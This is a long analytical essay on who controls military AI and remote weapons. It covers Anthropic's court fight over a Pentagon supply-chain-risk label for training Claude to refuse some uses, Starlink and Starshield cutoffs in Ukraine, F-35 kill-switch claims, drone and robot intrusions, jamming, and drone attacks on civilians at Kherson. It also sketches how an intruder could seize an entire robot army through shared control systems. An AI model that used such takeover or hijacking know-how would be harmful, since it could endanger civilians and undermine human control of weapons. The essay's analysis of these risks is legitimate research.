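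### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one against each designation. The courts reached opposite results within a month of each other.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, one judge | 25 September 2026, 2–1 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
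| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Lin mainly found that the government had punished Anthropic for what it said in public, which violates the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Someone who claims retaliation has to show that they spoke on a protected subject, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If they succeed, the government must prove that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

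The government argued that it would have acted anyway, because Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms was reason enough. Lin was not persuaded. The limits had been in place for two years while the department cleared and praised the company. In his memorandum, Michael had partly blamed the rise in risk on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth and Trump had attacked its ideology when they announced the ban, which extended to agencies with no part in national security. Lin also found that the department had denied Anthropic a fair hearing. Michael's fear of a remote switch rested on a misunderstanding that the company could easily have cleared up if asked.

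She did not order the Pentagon to use Claude. The department, she wrote, is free to choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the designation under the broader law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation, in the plain meaning of the word, when it trains restrictions into the model. Katsas accepted that the company's intentions were noble, but he held that the statute covers what a supplier does to a product regardless of its motive.

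According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national security functions that the department considered necessary and within its contract. Michael had described the danger as one to soldiers' lives, and a refusal during an operation could plainly get soldiers killed. But the majority's legal test was met if the restrictions could keep Claude from working as the department wanted, even if no one died and no mission failed.

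The courts were therefore considering different kinds of control. Lin rejected the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, while the majority in Washington relied on what the company does to Claude before delivery. Both can be right about the facts, since a model that nobody can switch off from outside may still have been trained to refuse requests. ETV Bharat reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, because the statute there was different.

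The two rulings on retaliation are harder to reconcile. PJ Media reports that the majority attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms, not to its advocacy of AI safety. Lin had considered nearly the same events and rejected that explanation. The orders differed in breadth, which may explain part of the disagreement. A customer might well stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes and tell its contractors not to use the product in their work for it. Telling those contractors to cut all dealings with the supplier looks much more like punishment.

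### The dissent, and the request to think again

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to PJ Media, she argued that the majority had stretched "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended. Most of the words around it in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", describe an enemy's work, and a company that announces its restrictions in a contract doesn't fit that description well. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

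The judges had already shown their views at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box", meaning that nobody can fully work out from its inner workings why it answers as it does. Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. The same is true of every large language model, and in California the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals. This opacity is a reason for caution about using any such model in war, but it does not explain why the Pentagon should exclude only Anthropic's.

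The majority's reading could also affect other AI companies, which commonly train their models to refuse some requests, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. If that counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could use the same law against almost any of them. Anthropic made this objection on 13 October, when it asked the court to reconsider, either through the same panel or en banc (with all its active judges). The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's complaint that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The complaint is somewhat overstated, because the Secretary must still find a significant risk and consider milder measures, though the courts will evidently give him wide discretion in doing so.

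The request was still pending in late November. On 18 November the government urged the court to reject it, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, a suggestive but small sample.

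Meanwhile, the Pentagon could continue removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. But RedState, reporting on the ruling in September, listed weapons development among the uses Anthropic allows. The accounts conflict unless they describe different versions of the terms.

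### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its main public assurance was about technical access, as it promised to supply its models only through the cloud. Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater" in an internal message, which the press later published and Lin's order describes. He had just lost the same customer, so he was not a neutral judge.

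Keeping a model in the cloud keeps it out of the weapon itself, but the model can still choose the weapon's targets. Suppose a large model in a data centre goes through a night's surveillance pictures and lists twelve trucks to destroy. The army loads the list onto its drones, and a small recognition program on each drone finds a truck and hits it. Cloud-only supply rules out autonomous weapons in which the large model makes decisions on board during the attack, but it doesn't rule out this kind.

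Hosting a model in the cloud gives the supplier control only if the supplier can access the model there. The Pentagon got Claude Gov through partners' platforms, and outside cloud providers helped test each model. Anthropic could not see the prompts or shut the model down. How much control OpenAI has therefore depends on who runs the servers, who can read the traffic and who is allowed to cut it off.

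If OpenAI does have that ability, it has much the same power that Michael wrongly attributed to Anthropic. A Pentagon that feared being cut off mid-operation should worry more about a supplier that hosts its model than about one that hands it over for good. A possible explanation is that the department objected less to the power than to a supplier claiming the right to decide when to use it. Altman had reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the company claimed no such right.

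If OpenAI's contract includes the provision that Hegseth's January memorandum requires in every AI contract, the company cannot rely on contract terms to stop an autonomous attack that the law allows. It would then have to rely on the cloud and the screening programs to prevent what Anthropic wanted its two limits to prevent, without a clear right to refuse.

### Who should decide?

The best argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off the money for a war, but nobody can vote out the head of a software company. People may also think a supplier's limits are wise only because they happen to agree with them. Another company might refuse to let its model help defend a country whose government its founder dislikes, or might change its terms when it changes owners. If every supplier could set such limits, an army that depends on dozens of suppliers would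 have to fight under dozens of different sets of rules.

Michael told the California court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any wider part in operational decisions. Still, a commander facing an incoming missile can't wait for a company to answer the phone. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeal, that Lin gave too little weight to this sort of uncertainty. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects when a supplier that the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

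Anthropic's best argument rests on what a maker knows about its product. A company rates its crane for five tonnes because it has tested the crane and knows what tends to happen at six, and setting that limit doesn't put the company in charge of the building site. Anthropic described its usage policy partly in these terms, as covering applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". In January Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

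The crane comparison works well for autonomous weapons but badly for surveillance, because Claude may be perfectly able to sort through the private lives of millions of people, and that ability makes it dangerous to them. Anthropic's limit on surveillance was a political judgment about what a government should be able to do to its citizens, and the company told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A company is entitled to make such a judgment and to refuse to sell a tool for a purpose it thinks threatens people's freedom. But a rule against mass surveillance would be better coming from a legislature, which can bind every supplier and the government itself.

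On autonomous weapons, the supplier seems to have the stronger case. The Pentagon can test Claude, but the people who trained it have probably seen more of the ways it goes wrong, and an elected official's approval does not make Claude better at telling a tank from a digger. The government's argument about democracy justifies letting the Pentagon choose another supplier. Amodei had offered to make that switch easy, and Lin said the Pentagon was free to make it. It is much less clear that the argument justifies trying to ruin the supplier that declined.

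Neither argument is of much relevance to the farmer under the patrol route if he lives outside the United States. He cannot vote for the officials who are supposed to decide. Anthropic's surveillance limit covers Americans, and its policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. The Pentagon could have used Claude to study the farmer's movements and then killed him with a remote-controlled drone without breaking either of Anthropic's limits, as long as a person ordered the strike. The limit on autonomous warfare might have helped him, but only if the Pentagon kept a promise that Anthropic could not check.

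The courts' reasoning also left out the people whom an armed drone might hit. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains vital AI during a war. Courts generally weigh the interests of the parties before them, and neither party in this case was likely to be hit by a drone.

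Refusing also did little to limit what the Pentagon could do, because Hegseth had other vendors. An army that loses one supplier loses the ability to do something only if no other supplier has a model good enough for the task. But refusing could badly hurt the supplier. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it, and trade associations told the California court that their members feared the same treatment.

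Anthropic could withstand this. It first sold shares to the public on 19 November, at a value that a CNBC interviewer put at almost $2 trillion. A small company that makes target-recognition software and has one military customer would find it much harder to say no.

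## Who else can switch the machine off or take it over?

Anthropic could not access its model after delivering it. A company that runs a communications network has much more control, because its customer constantly depends on the network and the company can cut off service at any time. Exporting states and intruders can interfere with someone else's weapon in other ways.

Someone other than the operator might watch, disable or command an armed robot. Watching means seeing its camera picture or position. Disabling means grounding it or cutting it off from its operator. Commanding means controlling where it goes or shoots. Headlines about "hijacked" drones tend not to distinguish between these, and most known incidents involved only watching or disabling.

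### Kherson, 2022

Starlink is a satellite internet network owned by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Customers connect to its satellites through a terminal, a dish about the size of a pizza box. SpaceX gave Ukraine a first batch of terminals soon after Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, and donors including Poland, the United States and Germany sent more. Ukrainian troops came to rely on them to talk to each other, aim artillery and watch footage from their drones.

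Around 30 September 2022, Musk reportedly told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage over areas including Kherson, a southern region that Ukraine was trying to retake. Three people familiar with the order described it to Reuters, whose investigation The Asian Age reprinted as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). They said staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces blamed the blackout for a failed attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav, a town that Ukraine later retook.

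SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without naming an error. Musk did not respond, but a few months earlier he had written, "We would never do such a thing." The outage is hard to doubt, because people who lost their connections described it and some media mentioned it at the time. The claim that Musk ordered it comes from three people whom Reuters did not name. More recent coverage, such as Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026), presents his order as fact, though the public evidence is too weak for that.

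A separate dispute concerns Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered Starlink coverage there disabled to stop a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Starlink had never covered Crimea and that he had refused a request to extend it. Isaacson then conceded that his account was flawed. People still confuse the two episodes. In a November 2026 letter to Musk, for example, senators mentioned restrictions "near Crimea" but cited the Reuters report about Kherson (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2026).

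An army can plan around a gap in coverage that it knows about, but not around a link that disappears during an attack.

The three people who described the Kherson order believed that Musk feared a Russian nuclear response to Ukraine's advance, and a former White House staffer told Reuters that some senior US officials had the same fear. So Musk may have been trying to protect a great many people. But no government is known to have asked him to. As Fortune (2023) reported, Senator Jack Reed objected that no private citizen "can have the last word" on American national security.

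### A list of permitted terminals

Russian troops used Starlink too, although SpaceX has never officially sold it in Russia. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, the first reports came in 2024, when soldiers in occupied Ukraine were using terminals that buyers had imported through third countries and registered to front men. By the end of 2025 Russian forces were mounting terminals on drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the lines.

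A satellite link makes an attack drone considerably more dangerous. The Shahed, Russia's standard long-range attack drone, normally flies to coordinates entered beforehand. According to Ukrainian News (2026), an operator with a Starlink connection can instead steer the BM-35, which has a range of up to 500 kilometres, in real time, for instance towards a moving target. On 27 January 2026, Russian Shaheds reportedly carrying Starlink terminals hit a civilian train in the Kharkiv region, according to Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026).

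SpaceX and the Ukrainian government then acted within days. According to a chronology in the trade publication DroneXL (2026), a speed limit on terminals took effect on 31 January, Musk declared the measures a success on 1 February, and on 5 February the network cut off every terminal in Ukraine that was not on an approved list. DroneXL counts eleven days from the train attack to the shutdown, but its own dates give nine. The Pentagon and SpaceX took months when they worked on the same problem in 2024.

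*Countering russian drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes the list, or "whitelist", as a joint project in which the ministry decides which terminals to authorise and SpaceX enforces the decision. Civilians and companies had to register their terminals. Even authorised terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly, a precaution that *Starlink registration* attributes to the ministry. The shutdown also cut Russian ground troops off from the internet service they had built their frontline communications around. Because the list identifies dishes rather than the people holding them, a captured terminal may keep working until its owner reports it missing.

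This protected the passengers on a train in Kharkiv. They had no say over the Russian operators, but SpaceX, a company in Texas, could stop those operators from steering. The protection depended on SpaceX agreeing to provide it, and the speed limit could work against either side.

### The speed limit returns

Ukraine also uses Starshield, SpaceX's military service, which runs over the Starlink satellites with extra security. On the night of 13–14 October 2026, Ukrainian units found that Starshield terminals lost their connection above a certain speed. The drones kept flying, but their operators could lose contact with them, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). Interceptor drones were badly affected because they have to fly fast to catch Shaheds, especially the newer jet-powered ones. Units cancelled some missions.

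Accounts of the speed threshold differ. Interfax-Ukraine's *Pentagon refuses to probe Starlink, Starshield restrictions in Ukraine* gives a range of 72 to 161 kilometres an hour, depending on the equipment. Nine senators, in a letter published with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Tillis Lead Bipartisan Senators* (2026), mentioned a Ukrainian test that put the limit at about 101 kilometres an hour, while SpaceX had reportedly acknowledged a limit of 161. On 24 October Ukraine's defence ministry announced that connections were stable at more than 400 kilometres an hour.

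Nobody has taken responsibility for the limit on Starshield.

| Who gave the account | Who or what caused the limit |
|---|---|
| Musk | The US military, and ultimately the president |
| President Trump | Not him; he said he would like to find out |
| Defense Secretary Hegseth | Not the Pentagon; Starlink can make decisions about its terms of service |
| The White House | A "technical malfunction" |
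| Three officials who spoke to Reuters | The White House, which directed the Pentagon |
| Officials and others who spoke to the Wall Street Journal | Musk, who by one person's account had first talked to Trump |

The Reuters account, summarised in h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026), and the Journal's, which appeared in Hindustan Times as *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*, both rely on unnamed sources. The two accounts may be compatible. According to the Journal, SpaceX representatives called the White House during the uproar to try to agree on a message that the two had coordinated. According to Kyiv Independent's *Pentagon watchdog rejects bipartisan plea to investigate Starlink disruption, AP reports*, Trump ordered Musk on 21 October to lift the restrictions, three days before normal speeds returned. If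 that is right, the president could at least get the limit removed, whoever had imposed it.

Musk has admitted to restricting the civilian service. *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he accused Ukraine of using commercial Starlink for offensive drone strikes, against its terms of service, and said SpaceX had closed the "loophole". Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, replied that long-standing restrictions made such strikes impossible. The low-speed rule from February supports his claim if it was still in force in October.

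Starshield is harder for Musk to explain that way, because the US government buys it under contract. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, told Musk in a letter of 20 November that the use of commercial satellites "in no way" entitles SpaceX to change the military service on its own (Himes 2026). Himes was asking for a briefing for at least the third time. Other members of Congress wrote that either a contractor had made life-and-death decisions alone or Trump had restricted an ally's communications (Office of Rep. Liccardo 2026). The Pentagon's inspector general declined to investigate and suggested that the senators ask the Air Force.

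The trouble then returned, and on 12 November Reuters' *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (2026) reported President Volodymyr Zelensky's complaint of a 161-kilometre speed limit along the entire front and over occupied territory. SpaceX denied changing anything, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Перебои Starshield могут помешать Украине сдерживать наступление РФ и проводить контратаки* (2026). By 27 November service was normal over the territory Ukraine held but still restricted over occupied land. *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that in early December Kyiv said SpaceX had cited a technical issue, while Musk maintained that he had restricted only Starlink.

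No one has given a much better answer than the one Zelensky gave the BBC. Kyiv Independent's *Starshield restrictions still hampering Ukraine's drone defenses, Zelensky tells BBC* quotes him as saying, "Technically SpaceX, politically - I don't know, I really don't know."

The speed limit also hampered both attack and defence, because the network can measure how fast a terminal is moving but not whether the drone carrying it is about to bomb a depot or stop a Shahed on its way to a block of flats. It may have made people who live beside a Russian depot slightly safer, but it made people in Kyiv less safe. It probably did little to protect Russia's oil refineries, although Trump and Musk had both been angry about Ukrainian attacks on them. Beskrestnov said that the drones that reach the refineries fly at 70 to 90 kilometres an hour and don't use Starlink.

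### Could Washington turn off an ally's jets?

A state that exports weapons keeps some control over them after the sale, but that control works more slowly. In March 2025, after the United States abruptly suspended military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, newspapers in several European countries asked whether the F-35, a piloted American stealth fighter their governments had bought, contained a "kill switch", a hidden means of disabling it from a distance.

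No public evidence shows that the F-35 fighter jet has a kill switch. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme stated on 18 March 2025 that "There is no kill switch". Breaking Defense (2025) reported the denial that day, and it also appears in *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*, on the website of the jet's maker, Lockheed Martin. Two weeks earlier, Belgium's chief of defence, Frederik Vansina, had said he had no indication that such a thing was possible. Both had reasons to be reassuring, the Pentagon office as a seller and Vansina as a customer. The aircraft runs on proprietary software, so buyers would have difficulty proving that there is no switch, but those who think there is one have offered only suspicion.

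The stronger worry is losing ordinary support. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* quotes Vansina himself pointing out that the programme relies on worldwide logistics, with spare parts circulating between user countries. A country that stops receiving parts has to ground some aircraft to repair others. Countries that fly the jet also need software updates and mission data, the files that help an aircraft's sensors recognise particular radars and missiles. An F-35 with old files can still take off, but its pilot may not get a proper warning about an air defence system that the enemy introduced last month.

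This dependence gives the supplier less control than a remote kill switch would, because a shortage of parts could not stop an aircraft already on its way to a target. The buyer can also see a shortage coming, and can hold out for longer if it has stockpiled parts. Xataka On therefore goes too far in calling the dependence functionally equivalent to a kill switch, and The Geopolitics' *The F-35 Kill Switch is the Spare Parts* makes much the same case. Refusing to deliver the aircraft gives the supplier more control than withholding parts. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air defence system, and Turkey never got the jets it had ordered.

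The evidence on the F-35 doesn't settle the question for drones, because part of Vansina's argument was that the F-35 "is not a remote-controlled aircraft", and many armed drones are remote-controlled. If the exporting state also controls the satellite link, it can ground the drones quickly as well as slowly. Fortune (2025) described Canada and European countries reconsidering their F-35 orders over the issue, and buyers of drones have more cause for concern.

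### What intruders have managed

In the best-documented intrusion into American drones, insurgents in Iraq intercepted the drones' video. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2009 that US forces had found recordings of Predator video on insurgents' laptops. The insurgents had captured it with cheap, commercially available software, because the drones were transmitting some of their video unencrypted. Officials had known about the gap since the war in Bosnia in the 1990s but had assumed that local enemies couldn't exploit it. They said they had no evidence that anyone had interfered with a flight. Even so, the insurgents could learn from the video which roads and houses the Americans were watching.

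Two years later, Iran captured an RQ-170, a stealthy American surveillance drone, but how it did so is less clear. In December 2011 Iranian television showed the drone, which looked almost undamaged. Iran claimed its electronic warfare specialists had brought it down. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that they had cut its communications and then deceived its navigation, so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base. American officials said the drone had malfunctioned and its operators had lost control of it.

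The good condition of the aircraft fits the Iranian story better than it fits a crash from high altitude. But the display hid the underside, where a rough landing would have done most of the damage, and neither government has published flight data that would settle the matter. Iran might also have done only half of what it claimed, cutting the link and leaving a faulty drone to come down by itself. Even if Iran's full account is true, the Iranians gave the drone a false location rather than flying it as its operators did.

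The clearest demonstrations that outsiders can take control of a robot come from unarmed models. In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed serious weaknesses in several models from Unitree, a Chinese company that sells four-legged and humanoid robots. In the spring they described an undocumented remote-access service in one of its robot dogs that let someone with the right key look through the cameras and operate the robot over the internet. In September they published a different flaw that let a person within wireless range take full control of several newer models. One compromised robot could then infect others nearby. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems. These were researchers' findings, not attacks on the public, but armies have mounted guns on similar robot dogs in exercises.

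| Case | Watching | Disabling | Commanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink over Kherson, 2022 | Not reported | Yes, by cutting links; SpaceX disputes the report | No |
| Starshield in Ukraine, 2026 | Not reported | Partly, above a certain speed | No |
| F-35 exports, 2025 | Not at issue | Possible over months; no evidence of a remote switch | No |
| Predator video, 2009 | Yes | No | No |
| RQ-170, 2011 | Only after capture | Iran says yes; the US blames a malfunction | Iran claims to have misdirected it |
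| Unitree robots, 2025 | Yes, in researchers' hands | Yes, in researchers' hands | Yes, in researchers' hands |

Taking command of a machine is rarer partly because it is harder. Someone can disable a remote-controlled drone just by drowning out its messages, but to command it they have to send messages that it will accept as genuine. Armies also put more effort into protecting control signals than video feeds. But an intruder who took command of an armed machine would have good reason to keep quiet about it, as would the army that owned it, so this may happen more often than the public record suggests.

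### Jamming and recall

Jamming a machine means transmitting noise on the frequencies it uses so that it can't receive messages. Both armies in Ukraine do this constantly, so both are looking for drones that keep working when jammed. The available solutions differ in who can stop the drone after launch.

| How the operator reaches the drone | Can an enemy jam the link? | Can the operator call the drone back? | Can a network provider cut it off? |
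|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary radio | Yes, fairly easily at close range | Yes, until the jamming starts | No, if the army uses its own radios |
| Satellite | Yes, but with more difficulty | Yes, while the service works | Yes |
| Optical fibre unwinding behind the drone | No | Yes, until the fibre breaks | No |
| No link after launch | There is no link to jam | No | No |

The Insider reports that in February 2026 Ukraine's then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, complained that Russian drones with Starlink resisted electronic warfare while operators steered them from far away. Jamming had failed, so Ukraine asked SpaceX to cut the link. If the drones had found and chosen their own targets, the request would have been pointless because there would have been no link to cut.

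The enemy therefore can't jam a drone that needs no link, although they may still be able to confuse its satellite navigation or shoot it down. But the supplier can't restrain it either, and its own operator can't call it back, just as the patrol drone's operator couldn't after the link was lost. Optical fibre avoids this problem, but only over the length of the cable, and the cable can snag.

Designers could make a drone request permission again before it attacks, and return home if it gets no answer. This is better for the people below, but an army under heavy jamming won't want it, because the enemy could turn the drone back by blocking its signal. A cut-off time is easier for an army to accept. A drone that must stop attacking twenty minutes after launch needs no signal to do so, and a jammer can't prevent it from stopping, but the drone could still hit the wrong truck within that time.

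Suppliers who use their power may also lose it sooner. After the October restrictions, the Finnish satellite company Iceye, the telecoms company Nokia and Ukraine's defence ministry announced that they would explore satellite communications under Ukraine's own control, according to the Associated Press. That would let human operators keep controlling the drones without relying on a foreign provider. An army that can't afford satellites could more cheaply let the drone decide for itself.

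Villagers under a patrol route have no say over the army that flies the drones or the company that provides the drones' communications link. Jamming that link is one of the few ways they, or someone defending them, can affect what an armed drone does without owning a missile. They too lose that option when drones don't need a link.

### Breaking into an army

To take over an army of human soldiers, a plotter has to win over officers one at a time, and any of them may report him. If robots replaced most of the soldiers, an intruder who found one way into the system that sends their orders might gain command of all the robots at once. He could use them to attack the capital or a minority he hates. He could also switch most of them off and use the few that remain, which might be enough to seize power if nobody else could resist.

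Such openings are getting easier to find. In 2026 Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The usual advice is to use several different control systems, which makes it much less likely that an intruder takes over every robot but more likely that he takes over some. In an invented example, an army has 900 armed robots, and an intruder has a one-in-ten chance of breaking into any one control system. If all the robots share a system, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing all 900. If the army divides them equally among three unrelated systems, that chance falls to 0.1 per cent, but the chance that the intruder gets into at least one system rises to about 27 per cent. The army loses 90 robots on average in both cases.

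That is a good exchange only if the remaining 600 robots, or some people, can stop the 300. The controllers of the 600 need to notice in time and be willing to fight. The same applies if an insider has planted a secret loyalty in one maker's software, as long as the other makers' software doesn't share it.

The calculation also assumes that the three systems fail independently, and real ones often don't. Three makers may use the same operating system, buy the same radio module or build on the same AI model. The September flaw affected both Unitree's robot dogs and its humanoids. Armies also have strong reasons to standardise, since a single type of robot is cheaper to buy, repair and train people on. The F-35 programme was counting on foreign sales of one basic aircraft to bring its costs down.

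An emergency off switch that reaches every robot helps against an intruder who has seized command, but another intruder who stole the switch could use it to shut down every robot. Giving each fleet its own switch, held by different people, would limit the damage from a theft. Separate switches would not stop robots that an intruder had reprogrammed and launched without a communications link. And if all the fleets depended on a single satellite provider, the army could still lose contact with them all in one night.

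## Who has been harmed by machines that others control?

In the best-documented drone attacks on civilians, operators watched live video and hit the targets they intended. Nobody had hacked the controls, and no communications link had failed. The attacks took place around Kherson, in southern Ukraine, where the Dnipro River has separated the two armies since November 2022. Ukraine holds the city and the right bank, and Russia holds the left.

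Most of the firm evidence of harm in war concerns drones that people steer. A few reports describe autonomous weapons killing people, but the evidence for these is weaker.

### Kherson, where the operators could see

The central finding of *They are hunting us* (2025) is that Russian operators on the left bank have systematically attacked civilians across the river since July 2024. The report is by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, a three-member panel that reports to the UN Human Rights Council. The commission's investigators interviewed 91 people from the area, including survivors, witnesses and medical staff. They examined more than 300 videos of attacks and geolocated 124 of them by matching the roads and buildings shown to real places. They also traced and interviewed people who appeared in the videos, and collected death certificates and medical reports.

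Much of the evidence came from the attackers' own side. Russian channels on the messaging service Telegram posted videos of attacks almost daily, often with music, and the Commission concluded that the footage could only have come from the drones' cameras. The busiest channel had more than 50,000 followers and had registered with the Russian authorities. An army will find these videos harder to dismiss as enemy propaganda than a villager's testimony, because its own supporters published them to boast.

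In September 2024 a drone followed a 23-year-old woman as she cycled towards the city centre, and dropped an explosive that injured her leg. A channel posted the video and added, with a smiley face, that rescuers could not get near her. Some operators waited until a car had stopped and its passengers had opened the doors before dropping an explosive, which probably made the blast deadlier. Others attacked ambulances. In the village of Stanislav, a drone wounded a man on a moped, and a drone then dropped two explosives on an ambulance while its crew was giving him first aid.

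The operators could see that they were attacking civilians. Most of the attacks happened in daylight, and the Commission found no soldiers or military equipment near the victims in the cases it investigated.

Many proposals for controlling autonomous weapons would have a person watch the attack and be able to stop it. Every drone at Kherson had such a person. One channel announced that any movement inside a "red zone" was a target. Much like the settings of an autonomous weapon, this specified an area and a crude description of what to hit. The operators had the judgment that a machine lacks, and they used it to time their attacks for when car doors opened. A watching operator protects people on the ground only if he wants to spare them or fears punishment for harming them.

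The supplier's rules didn't protect them either. Most of the drones the Commission could identify were camera drones from DJI, a Chinese company that sells them to the public. Russian units had modified them to carry explosives. DJI had suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 and forbidden its dealers to sell for combat use. As with Anthropic's limits on Claude, the supplier could not enforce these rules once someone else had the product.

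### How many people, and what crime?

The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine relied on official casualty counts. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by drones in two districts of Kherson province between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. In October 2025 the Commission (2025) issued another report, covering more than 300 kilometres of riverbank and coast in three provinces. Local authorities there reported more than 200 dead and 2,000 injured since July 2024. Human Rights Watch, which also investigated the Kherson attacks, described residents who listened for buzzing whenever they went out and looked for trees to hide under. Most of those who had stayed were older people or others who could not easily leave.

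In May 2025 the Commission concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity, along with the war crime of attacking civilians. It found that the attacks' primary purpose was to spread terror, and that publishing the videos was itself a war crime, an outrage upon the victims' dignity. It also said the attacks might amount to forcible transfer, the crime of driving a population out of its home, and by October it had concluded that they did. By then it had interviewed 226 people, some of them for a separate inquiry into deportations. These are investigators' conclusions, and no court has convicted anyone based on them.

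Russia does not recognise the Commission and had left 35 written requests unanswered by October 2025. Pitsuriak and Kovalenko (2026), in *UN*, report that the Commission's chair, Erik Møse, put the number at 41 a year later. Russia, like Ukraine, denies in general terms that it targets civilians, according to The Straits Times' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026), but a general denial does little to rebut a film of a drone circling a cyclist.

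Russia has also accused Ukraine of using drones against civilians on the occupied side of the river. The Commission tried to investigate but had no access to the territory and got no replies to its questions. The record is therefore much thinner for the occupied left bank, which does not mean that civilians there are safe. OSCE/ODIHR's *Civilian casualties rise sharply in Ukraine* (2026) reports severe humanitarian conditions in the occupied Kherson towns.

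An agreement between the controllers does seem to have helped. In October 2026 the war killed 6 civilians in Kherson province and injured 105, fewer than in previous months. UN monitors thought a temporary local ceasefire around the town of Oleshky might partly explain the fall, according to a Bulgarian report, *Кървав октомври 2026 г. 95% повече убити цивилни в Украйна* (2026).

### Has an autonomous weapon killed anyone?

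For several years the usual example was a possible case in Libya. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya described fighting in 2020, in which forces loyal to the government in Tripoli drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with four rotors that explodes when it reaches its target, had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. Newspapers soon announced that a robot had killed a person on its own for the first time, and campaigners still quote the report's phrase "fire, forget and find".

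The Panel had not written that. It grouped the Kargu-2 with remote-controlled drones and other weapons in one sentence, without distinguishing which of them hit whom. It described what the weapon's software allowed, but did not identify an attack in which the software had selected the target, or a person who had died in one. The Kargu-2's maker, STM, said that the drone attacks only when an operator presses a button. The Panel was monitoring an arms embargo, so it needed to show only that the weapon had reached Libya, which breached the embargo whether software or an operator selected the targets.

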